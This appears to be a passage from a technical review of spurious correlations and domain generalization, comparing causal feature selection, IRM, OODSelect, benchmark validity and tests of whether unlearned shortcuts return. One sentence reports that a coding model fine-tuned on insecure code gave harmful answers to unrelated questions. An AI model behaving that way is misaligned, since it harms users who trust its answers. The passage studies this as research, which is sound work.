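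Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose between them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Within error bars, models trained on all the features were the most accurate both in and out of distribution on all 16 tasks. Models trained on the "arguably causal" features came next, and those trained on the causal features came last. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and V-REx usually scored between ordinary models trained on the causal features and ordinary models trained on the arguably causal ones.

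Nastl and Hardt also checked 500 random subsets of the features for each task. None did significantly better than the full set, except in predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Dropping the skill that the question tests helped in that task, though this skill is among the clearest causes in the study.

This is good evidence against using only causal features, but weaker evidence against avoiding spurious ones. The sets of causal features were often tiny, such as five of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital, and in seven tasks the models that used them mostly predicted the most common label. Causal features also differ from core features. A diagnosis, for example, is supposed to depend on symptoms, which are effects of the disease. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict causal theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind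 of data.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at the three tasks where the causal features did worst. Many of those features had a link to the target that changed a lot between domains, while many non-causal features had a stable one. For income, the unstable features classified as causal included place of birth and race. Either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features, or the data lacked factors that affect both these features and the target.

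Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with a causal feature $x$ and non-causal features $r$:

$$y = ax + s\,b^{\top}r + \text{noise}.$$

In training, $s = 1$. The model with all the features did better when $s$ was still 1 in the test data, and the causal model did better when $s$ was −1. To compare them at values in between, suppose $x$ and $r$ are independent with mean zero, and let $B$ be the variance of $b^{\top}r$. On top of the noise, the expected squared error is $(1-s)^2B$ for the full model and $s^2B$ for the causal model. The full model is better whenever $s > 1/2$, so in this setup discarding the unstable features reduces the expected error only if their link to the target loses more than half its strength.

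### Why a non-causal feature can help

Hidden factors may explain why so many non-causal features were worth keeping. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of predicting who receives food stamps in different American states. A state's economic policies can affect both household income and the receipt of food stamps, but the data doesn't record those policies. A feature that reflects them can help a model adjust its predictions to the state, even though the feature doesn't itself affect who receives food stamps.

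One experiment illustrates the danger with artificial data in which $y$ rises with $x$ inside every domain but falls with $x$ when the domains are pooled. A regression on $x$ alone learned the wrong direction, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO behaved similarly. Adding a feature that reflected the hidden factor improved the predictions.

On eight of the tabular datasets, however, the full set of features did not always win. These are average accuracies in new domains, in per cent:

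| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features. These figures are averages over random settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned each method and picked the best model, which may account for some of the difference. The strict causal selection did worst in every row.

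A developer with a few labelled examples from the target domain can check which features to keep. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear regression. In its example, a skin-cancer model is applied to a population with a different skin tone. One symptom's link to the disease changes, and a second symptom's link may also change. A model that uses only the causes of cancer is safe, but if the second symptom is unaffected, ignoring it discards useful information.

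Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of target labels needed to choose reliably between two such models is proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their expected squared error on the target. With fewer labels, no algorithm can reliably match the better model. Large shifts tend to produce a large $\Delta$, so knowledge of causes is most useful when the domains are very different.

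### Keeping the feature and relearning its meaning

The unstable features that IRM discards would still be useful if the model could learn how they relate to the label in a new domain. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to learn this without labels from that domain.

Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first uses several training domains to learn a stable predictor, for which they use IRM's penalty, and a separate set of unstable features. In the new domain, the stable predictor assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled examples. A second classifier learns to predict these from the unstable features. Since the provisional labels contain errors, the method then corrects the result:

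$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x_u) = \frac{\Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid x_u) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Here $x_u$ is the unstable feature, $\hat y$ is the provisional label, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the shares of true 0s and true 1s that get the right provisional label. The method can estimate both shares without true labels if the stable predictor's predicted probabilities are accurate.

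In Colored MNIST, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The method draws each provisional label at random using the stable predictor's probability, so the provisional label is right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. If only 10% of red digits in the new domain have the label 1, the provisional label will be 1 for $0.1 \times 0.625 + 0.9 \times 0.375 = 40\%$ of them, which makes colour look nearly useless. The correction recovers the true figure, $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$. Combining colour with the digit then gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the digit alone.

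The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among examples with the same label in the same domain. On artificial data that meets this condition, ERM reached 9.9% accuracy in the new domain, IRM 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%. On a second artificial dataset that violates it, Stable Feature Boosting still reached 88.6%. It also beat ERM on all four styles of PACS, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. But on the tissue slides of Camelyon17, all the methods did about equally well once tuned.

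These results are a strong objection to discarding unstable features whenever a developer can collect unlabelled data from the new domain. Developers still need to find the stable features, because the provisional labels come from the stable predictor. If that predictor in fact relies on the background, the second classifier will learn the wrong link from its labels. Adaptation also can't help a model that must work on the first picture from a new camera, because there is no data to adapt to yet.

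### When accuracy is not the reason

In all of these comparisons, a feature is worth keeping if it improves accuracy, but that is the wrong test when the objection to a feature is that using it would be unfair. Bell and Wang cite Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which learned from résumés that came mostly from men and ranked women's résumés lower. Even if gender predicted past hiring decisions perfectly in every country and year, an employer would still have good reason not to use it.

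Online abuse is a harder example because the correlation is real. Some minorities receive so much abuse that comments mentioning them are more likely to be toxic. A filter that uses this correlation can be more accurate overall while blocking harmless comments by and about those minorities. Reddy and colleagues exclude cases with sensitive attributes from their argument for using all predictive information, and they acknowledge that removing information about these attributes can reduce accuracy.

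A rule of keeping only causal features wouldn't exclude these features either, because race was among the causal features for predicting income. Developers also can't treat every protected attribute as spurious. Sex was among the causal features for diabetes, and a clinic may want its screening tool to take it into account. In CelebA, researchers treat gender as spurious for recognizing blond hair partly because it is a protected attribute, though Bell and Wang doubt that using it for this task would do much harm.

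## Whether real shifts punish models that use spurious features

Unfairness can be a reason to remove a feature even when the feature improves accuracy. More often, people remove a feature because they expect it to cause errors in a new domain, but the evidence for this is less clear than the standard examples suggest. If spurious features often caused such errors, the models that used them best would have the highest in-distribution accuracy and do badly in other domains. Studies of "accuracy on the line" found the opposite pattern, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher accuracy in new domains. Many researchers took this to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

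Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain the pattern differently in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (ICLR 2026). They argue that most benchmarks contain no shift that makes the spurious correlation misleading, so a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on the test. They call such a benchmark misspecified because it cannot measure the robustness it is supposed to measure.

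### When a shift does harm

According to an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the condition is that, in the new domain, the link between the non-causal feature and the label either reverses or becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

We can write this out for a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The bird feature has average $\mu_c y$ and noise $\sigma_c$ in every domain. In the new domain, the background feature has average $\mu_s' y$ and noise $\sigma_s'$. If the noise is normal and independent, a classifier with positive weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ does worse there than one that uses only the bird when

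$$\frac{w_c\,\mu_c + w_s\,\mu_s'}{\sqrt{w_c^2\sigma_c^2 + w_s^2\sigma_s'^2}} \;<\; \frac{\mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

Take the earlier example in which both features have average $1.5y$ and noise 1 in training, so the best classifier weights them equally. The inequality then holds once $\mu_s'$ drops below about 0.62, or 41% of its training value. It also holds if the average stays at 1.5 and the noise grows to more than 1.73 times its old size. So the link does not have to reverse. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of three classifiers that rely on the background to different degrees:

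| Weight on background, relative to bird | Training domain | Link at half strength | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.5 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 91.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 85.6 | 50.0 |

The ranking in the last two columns is the reverse of the one in training. At half strength, both classifiers that use the background still beat the one that ignores it, so a benchmark with that shift would make the shortcut look harmless.

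*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated a shift that reversed the correlation between colour and label. Colour agreed with 98% of the training labels. ERM's test accuracy was 14%, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85%.

According to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, accuracy on the line disappears when their condition holds. But whether it disappears also depends on which models one compares. Suppose every model gives the background half the weight of the bird, and the models differ only in how well they recognize birds, with $\mu_c$ between 1 and 2. If the link reverses, the weakest model falls from 94.1% to 58.8% and the strongest from 99.3% to 86.8%. On the probit scale, these models lie exactly on a rising line, although each would do better in the new domain if it ignored the background. A line therefore suggests, but doesn't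 prove, that a benchmark doesn't punish shortcuts.

### The audit

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the leading datasets for accuracy on the line, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, a collection with shifts between real hospitals, regions and groups of people. Most datasets showed it, and only a few were well specified. Colored MNIST is well specified by construction, because the link between colour and label reverses at test time. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account from the university where much of the work took place, reports that the team also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments.

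This fits the estimates of Ye and colleagues, who found almost no correlation shift in PACS or Terra Incognita. Removing a shortcut does not help on a test where the shortcut still works, and it may reduce accuracy.

Averaging results over domains can hide the problem, even in a suitable dataset. In Colored MNIST, colour usually indicates the correct label in two of the three domains, but the relationship is reversed in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that standard methods did well on the first two and badly on the third. This gap remained after adding another domain with the usual relationship, but adding one with the reversed relationship brought the worst result much closer to the middle one, because training then included examples of the reversal.

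Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, be wary of averages over datasets, and look for other ways to select models. The first recommendation makes sense for comparing methods that remove spurious features, but it doesn't help measure how often such features do harm, because it selects tests where harm is likely. The audit's results could mean that benchmark builders missed the dangerous shifts, or that ordinary changes of hospital, camera and region seldom reverse a correlation. Most of the audited datasets come from real sources, so the second explanation deserves more weight than the word "misspecified" suggests.

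### Looking inside the test sets

A third possibility is that the benchmarks already contain the harmful shifts, but only in some test examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method to look for such examples.

They first train hundreds or thousands of models on the same in-distribution data, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the settings. For each model they record its in-distribution accuracy and which out-of-distribution examples it gets right. OODSelect then searches for a subset of $S$ examples on which the models with high in-distribution accuracy do worst compared with the others. Trying every subset is impossible, so each example gets a number $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent minimizes

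$$\operatorname{corr}\big(a_{\text{in}},\,a_{\text{out}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Here $a_{\text{in}}$ lists the models' in-distribution accuracies and $a_{\text{out}}(s)$ lists their accuracies on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset at the intended size.

The table gives the largest subset for each dataset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower:

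| Dataset | Unseen domain | Models | Test examples | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | A fifth collection of scans | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | Comments about one demographic group | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS, everyday objects | One of four photo collections | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
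| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | One camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | Sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Over the whole test set, the correlation was 0.85 for the X-rays and 0.98 for CivilComments. The CivilComments result seems inconsistent with the concern about that dataset in the audit, which suggests that whether a dataset passes can depend on which part of it is used as the new domain.

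The X-ray models were trained on four public collections to distinguish scans with any abnormal finding from scans with none, then tested on scans from a fifth. Normal scans made up 39% of the selected scans and 38% of the full set, so a change in class frequencies doesn't explain the result. The selected scans included more labelled with less common pleural conditions (problems of the lining around the lungs), at 68% against 61%. By subtraction, the share among the scans left out was about 38%. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly between the selected scans and the full set.

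In Terra Incognita, the models were trained on photographs from three camera locations and tested on a fourth. The photographs that OODSelect left out looked like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The ones it selected included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The correlation was 0.89 across all the test photographs, but −0.77 in a selected subset of 1,000. A cue tied to daylight could produce this negative correlation if the models that relied on it most did best in training and worst at night.

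### Whether the search creates what it finds

OODSelect looks for subsets with a negative correlation, so finding them is weak evidence by itself. With enough examples, the better models in any collection will fail on some by chance.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models into three groups. They use 60% of the models to choose the examples, another 20% to tune the search, and the last 20% to report the correlation. A subset that only fits quirks of the first group should fail on the last. In a stricter version, they put whole families of architectures on only one side of the split, which changes the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion. Subsets chosen separately at different sizes also overlap more than random ones would.

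They also compared the selected subsets with others of the same size. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect finds more than difficult or mislabelled examples. Choosing the images farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not find the negative correlations either.

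These checks make pure chance an unlikely explanation, but the paper's detailed results weaken some of its headline figures. A few extreme models can determine an ordinary correlation, so the paper also reports rank correlations, which are less sensitive to them. For the X-rays and CivilComments, the rank correlations agree with the ordinary ones. For the 60,000 images from Hospital 5, the ordinary correlation is −0.62 and the rank correlation is +0.28. The largest subset from that hospital for which both correlations are below −0.3 has 15,000 images, or 10% of the total instead of 41%. In the Terra Incognita example with 1,000 photographs, the rank correlation is only −0.22, though it reaches −0.54 in the subset of 1,500.

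Wrong labels could also explain part of the pattern. A better model is more likely to classify a mislabelled scan correctly, which the test counts as an error. The same effect would appear in held-out models even without a spurious feature. The comparison with the hardest examples doesn't fully rule this out, because the correlation was −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest X-rays. But it was −0.98 on OODSelect's own subset of that size, so mislabelled or otherwise difficult scans probably don't explain the whole pattern.

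A subset can also be large when the choice of model matters for only a small share of its images. Suppose a weaker model classifies 600 of 1,000 photographs correctly and a stronger model 400. Adding 9,000 easy photographs that both classify correctly makes the subset ten times as large, and the stronger model still does worse, with 94% accuracy against 96%. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls as models get stronger, not how far it falls. The 55,000 X-rays may therefore include many on which the choice of model makes no difference, and 77% is not the share of patients whom a shortcut harmed.

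Running the same search on held-out data from the training distribution would be a useful control. A domain shift could not explain any large subset with a negative correlation there, and the subset's size would give a baseline for the figures in the table.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks. On the selected subsets, these models' correlations were all positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against taking this as robustness. Neither the training data nor the test data of a benchmark is in-distribution for such a model in the usual sense, and the model may already have seen both. The result does show that the subsets depend on the models studied and their training data.

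The published abstract of the same paper says that accuracy on the line "can be" a result of pooling different examples, while a preprint says it "often" is. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. OODSelect shows that a good average can hide patients or animals on which the better models do worse. A hospital would want to know about such patients even if the average held up. But the search doesn't identify the feature responsible, and attempts to automatically describe the subsets it finds gave inconsistent results.

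### Benchmarks built to contain a shortcut

Researchers could avoid these uncertainties by testing only on datasets with a known spurious feature. Results on those datasets would be more convincing if the same methods worked on all of them.

*Change is Hard* introduced SubpopBench, a testbed for 22 methods on datasets with spurious correlations, unequal class sizes and missing groups. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the published SubpopBench results across datasets in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. Worst-group accuracies on these two datasets were negatively correlated, and those on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. The standard deviation across methods was about six points on both Waterbirds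 and NICO++, so their disagreement doesn't come from one dataset being too easy to separate the methods.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree most with the benchmarks it most resembles.

The third requirement needs a measure of likeness, for which they introduce a statistic called $K$. They train one network with ERM and another with group reweighting, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels of the worst test group:

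$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}},\, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}},\, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

If the reweighted network gives a picture's correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM network gives it 0.3, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 0.98. A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. Counting how often label and background go together would not show how easily a network can learn each of them. For example, a network that sees only greyscale digits cannot use colour, however well colour predicts the label. $K$ fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds, and rose when they added noise to the birds.

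The table shows some of their results. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows:

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
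| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |

ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks rely on image backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI fails only the third. For NICO++, $K$ is −0.47, which means reweighting reduced the network's confidence in the right answers in the worst group.

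That negative value helps explain the conflict with Waterbirds. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) found that its dataset had the lowest concept shift and the highest covariate shift of the nine compared. The NICO++ dataset mainly tests diversity shift, while Waterbirds tests correlation shift, so a single ranking of methods across both would mean little.

However, $K$ measures how much reweighting helps, so it is high for datasets where balancing the groups works and would be low for a spurious correlation that reweighting cannot fix. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave almost the same values, but Group DRO is also a balancing method. This reliance on balancing may partly explain why reweighting, resampling and Group DRO were among the most consistent of the 22 methods.

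Bell and colleagues suggest computing $K$ for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest $K$. Compared with using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points on six of eight datasets and lowered it by 0.9 and 3.6 points on the other two. Those gains are small for a procedure that requires group labels and two trained networks. The comparison is also dated, since it used ResNet-50 and BERT, an early language model.

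*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong, as is common in safety-critical work. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that these methods suit datasets like Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, where the spurious signal is simple and shifts a lot, but that the subtler shifts in DomainBed can violate the conditions the methods need.

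Its experiment on a version of Colored MNIST suggests that the amount of training data matters too. With 500 training images, ordinary training (ERM) reached 69.0% out-of-distribution accuracy, IRM 72.0%, and a network that saw only greyscale images 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. More data shrank the gap between ERM and the greyscale network from 13 points to 3, at least at this strength of correlation.

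### What happens when researchers reverse the link

If the methods help only when relying on a shortcut lowers accuracy, they should outperform ERM on tests where it does. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) tests this with generated photographs of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In half of its tasks, each breed appears mostly on its own background in training and on a different breed's background in the test. In the other half, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds in training, and the pairs swap backgrounds in the test.

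They tuned every method by DomainBed's procedure but, unlike DomainBed, did not find that the methods tied. With a ResNet-18, ERM averaged 63.1% over the six tasks and CORAL 70.8%. The best method, which also matches features across domains, averaged 71.9%. On the hardest swapped task it scored 58.3%, against 47.0% for ERM. So the choice of test matters, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue. But not every method designed for the reversal beat ERM, since IRM averaged 60.6%.

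In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM and seven other methods on records from intensive care units in four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. They ran each method on the original data and then on versions with an added shift.

One version gave the model a corrupted copy of the label as an extra input. At the strongest setting, this input agreed with the label in 100%, 90% and 80% of cases in the three training domains, and in 10% of cases in the test domain. At the weakest setting, the training figures were 60%, 50% and 40%, so the input was useless on average and using it would do little to lower the training loss that ERM minimizes. Other versions added noise related to the label, or sampled men and women so that the condition was more common in one sex.

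On the real X-rays, no method consistently did significantly better than ERM. In the intensive care data, some methods did slightly better under some of the added shifts, but only when the spurious correlation was strong. In the versions with different rates for men and women, the methods could not make the model fairer than ERM did without losing overall performance.

The clinical results limit what one can infer from Spawrious. Reversing the link between a spurious feature and the label can expose a difference between methods, but in hospital data the difference was small even when researchers created the reversal themselves. Neither experiment measures how often a real change of hospital shifts agreement between the feature and the label from 90% to 10%.

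### Tests that could settle the question

Settling whether real shifts hurt models that use spurious features requires real changes that reverse a known correlation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. In the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If an epidemic reversed this difference, a detector that relied on recognizing the hospital would start to rank patients in the wrong order. This test would not require pasting in backgrounds or searching for a difficult subset.

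Such a test would be fairest if researchers named the suspect feature and finalized their models before looking at the new data. They would also need models that recognize the disease about equally well but differ in how much they rely on the hospital. Otherwise, models that are better at recognizing the disease could stay ahead for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, as in the example where every model used the background.

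A pandemic changes more than one correlation, though. It may bring a disease that looks different on a scan, which is a diversity shift, and it changes who comes to hospital. Comparing patients with the same disease before and after would remove some of these other differences. A single event would show that reversals can do harm, as Colored MNIST already does in principle, but it would not show how common they are. To measure that, researchers would have to follow many models into ordinary use, choose the sites without regard to the results, and record how often the known correlations weaken so much that relying on them lowers accuracy.

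## Whether the feature is gone or only unused

Last-layer retraining gave some of the best results on Waterbirds while leaving the background in the network's representation. If the goal is only to classify birds, it matters little whether the network no longer represents the background or just gives it no weight, because a duck in a forest gets the right label either way. The difference matters once someone trains the network further or moves it to a new domain.

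One reason to leave the feature in place is that other tasks may need it. An ecologist can reuse the ornithologist's network to sort pictures by habitat only if the network still represents habitat. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly argues that a pretrained language model may use a factor for good reasons, so developers should leave the factor in place and only prevent fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) from creating new reliance on it. In one experiment, fine-tuning a coding model on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adjusting the gradient during fine-tuning prevented all of these answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

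The main reason to remove the feature is that later training can bring it back into use. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that two networks with identical outputs can come apart after a single training step. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of an input, and suppose someone updates only the head, on one example $x_i$, with step size $\eta$. The score of any other input $x$ then changes by

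$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss on $x_i$ with respect to the score. The change depends on the whole representation, including the parts that the head had ignored.

Suppose one network represents a picture by two numbers, +1 or −1 for the bird and +1 or −1 for the background, and its head ignores the second. Another network represents only the bird. Both make the same predictions until one training step on a waterbird over water updates their heads. The step changes the score of any other picture in proportion to the dot product of that picture's features with those of the training picture. For a waterbird on land, the dot product is 1 − 1 = 0 in the first network and 1 in the second, so only the second network's score improves. For another waterbird over water, the products are 2 and 1, so the first network's score improves more, because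 its head has started to use the background again.

A network can relearn a spurious feature after it has been removed. A hospital can keep a patient's deleted scans out of later training, but pictures of waterbirds will still contain water, so the network can relearn the background if someone trains all its layers further on biased data.

How much bias a network inherits from pretraining in practice seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pretraining tend to survive fine-tuning, sometimes even when the new data don't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that networks inherit biases, but corrected them with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data, often with almost no loss of accuracy. These results are compatible because training on counterexamples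 pushes a network to drop an old association much more than training on neutral data does.

### The Association Restoration Test

Worst-group accuracy measures whether a network currently avoids the shortcut, and a probe measures whether the feature is still readable from its representation. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) also measures whether the network's own head returns to the shortcut when the feature becomes stronger. The test changes each picture's representation but not the network.

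The first step finds a direction for the spurious feature within each class, using examples with known labels and backgrounds. For class $c$, Lu and Ji subtract the class average $\mu_c$ from each representation and remove half of whatever lies along the direction that separates the classes. Let $m_{c,\text{water}}$ and $m_{c,\text{land}}$ be the averages of the results for the two backgrounds. The direction is

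$$u_c = \frac{m_{c,\text{water}} - m_{c,\text{land}}}{\|m_{c,\text{water}} - m_{c,\text{land}}\|}.$$

Comparing backgrounds within one class avoids a problem with linear erasure, where unbalanced data made the estimated background direction point partly towards the bird.

The second step discards unreliable directions. It keeps $u_c$ only if the two backgrounds' averages along it differ by more than half the typical spread within each background, and there are at least 20 examples of each. Otherwise, the test leaves that class unchanged.

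The third step amplifies whatever remains of the feature in each test picture:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\big(u_c\cdot(h-\mu_c)\big)\,u_c.$$

The default is $\beta = 2$, which makes the component along $u_c$ three times as large. The original head then classifies $h'$. Suppose the head gives a waterbird on land a score of 1.5, where any positive score means "waterbird", and the land background has lowered that score by 0.6 compared with the average waterbird. Tripling the reduction to 1.8 lowers the score to 0.3, so the label stays correct. If the original reduction were 1, tripling it would lower the score to −0.5 and the network would predict "landbird".

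Since the head is linear, amplifying a direction changes a score only if the head already gives that direction some weight. The test can therefore detect a shortcut that the head still uses too weakly to cause many errors, but not one that the head ignores completely, even though a training step could revive it, as in the two-number example. "Restorable" therefore has a narrower meaning here than "likely to return after more training".

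### What the test found

Lu and Ji applied the test to ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs, a dataset in which small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. They included four methods adapted from unlearning, marked "A-" in the table, which train the network to make the spurious feature harder to predict within each class while still predicting the label accurately. A-NegGrad+ pursues this goal instead of forgetting particular examples. A-SCRUB also keeps the network close to a copy of the original. A-SalUn changes only the weights that matter most to the goal, and A-SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the spurious association.

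The table gives worst-group accuracy before the test, in per cent, and the drop after amplification, in points:

| Method | Waterbirds, before | Drop | CelebA, before | Drop | SpuCoDogs, before | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.8 | 7.3 | 36.7 | 22.8 | 33.4 | 31.4 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 50.3 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 2.7 | 77.4 | 2.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.3 | 9.2 | 81.7 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 11.4 |
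| Group DRO | 64.0 | 8.7 | 82.6 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 10.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 30.3 | 7.1 | 78.5 | 26.8 | 83.0 | 11.4 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9 | 28.2 | 81.8 | 35.7 | 70.6 | 36.2 |
| A-SCRUB | 28.3 | 19.9 | 57.2 | 32.8 | 55.8 | 45.8 |
| A-SalUn | 20.6 | 12.8 | 82.8 | 28.9 | 68.0 | 44.4 |
| A-SSD | 36.8 | 20.1 | 81.1 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 21.0 |

On CelebA, A-SSD appeared as good as Group DRO before the test, but its worst-group accuracy then fell from 81.1% to 33.3%, below that of the untreated ERM network. Retraining on balanced data held up best, although it started at only 50.3% on Waterbirds. A low starting accuracy also makes the damage look smaller. ERM lost just 7.3 points on Waterbirds because it started at only 11.8%, and A-SalUn lost about the same share of its accuracy. ERM's 11.8% is unusually low, since Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% for the same kind of network after long training.

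The spurious feature was still there in nearly all cases. A linear probe trained to identify the background within each class of Waterbirds was right 84.6% of the time on average for the treated networks, compared with 85.0% for ERM. The figures were 77.4% and 77.6% on CelebA, and 95.2% and 95.1% on SpuCoDogs. Last-layer retraining can't remove the feature, but its persistence is more surprising for the four adapted methods, which train against this kind of predictability. Their large drops may therefore reflect the limits of these first adaptations, which didn't delete the feature, more than the limits of unlearning.

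Several controls support the test. Random directions barely changed worst-group accuracy, and directions computed from shuffled background labels lowered it by about one point or less on average. Random directions are a weak control, because the head is unlikely to give them much weight in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Amplifying the direction that separates the classes is a stronger control. On Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points, slightly more than the 16.5 points in the real test. But it raised the rate of shortcut errors, in which the network labels a bird by its unusual background, by only 2.5 points, compared with 35.5 in the real test, so a drop in accuracy alone is poor evidence that a shortcut has returned.

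However, some of the published error rates conflict with the accuracies. With two classes, every mistake on a picture with an unusual background is a shortcut error, so the shortcut error rate can't exceed 100% minus the worst-group accuracy. For last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, the reported changes imply a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% after the test, which limits the shortcut error rate to 27.9%, but they also imply a shortcut error rate of 55.4%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so it's unclear how well last-layer retraining held up on that dataset.

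Lu and Ji combine the probe with the test to distinguish four outcomes. As rough guides, they call a feature readable if the probe's accuracy is above 70%, and a drop substantial if it is more than 15 points:

| | Small drop | Substantial drop |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature not readable** | Deleted from the representation | Missed by the probe |
| **Feature readable** | Present, but decoupled from the head | Restorable |

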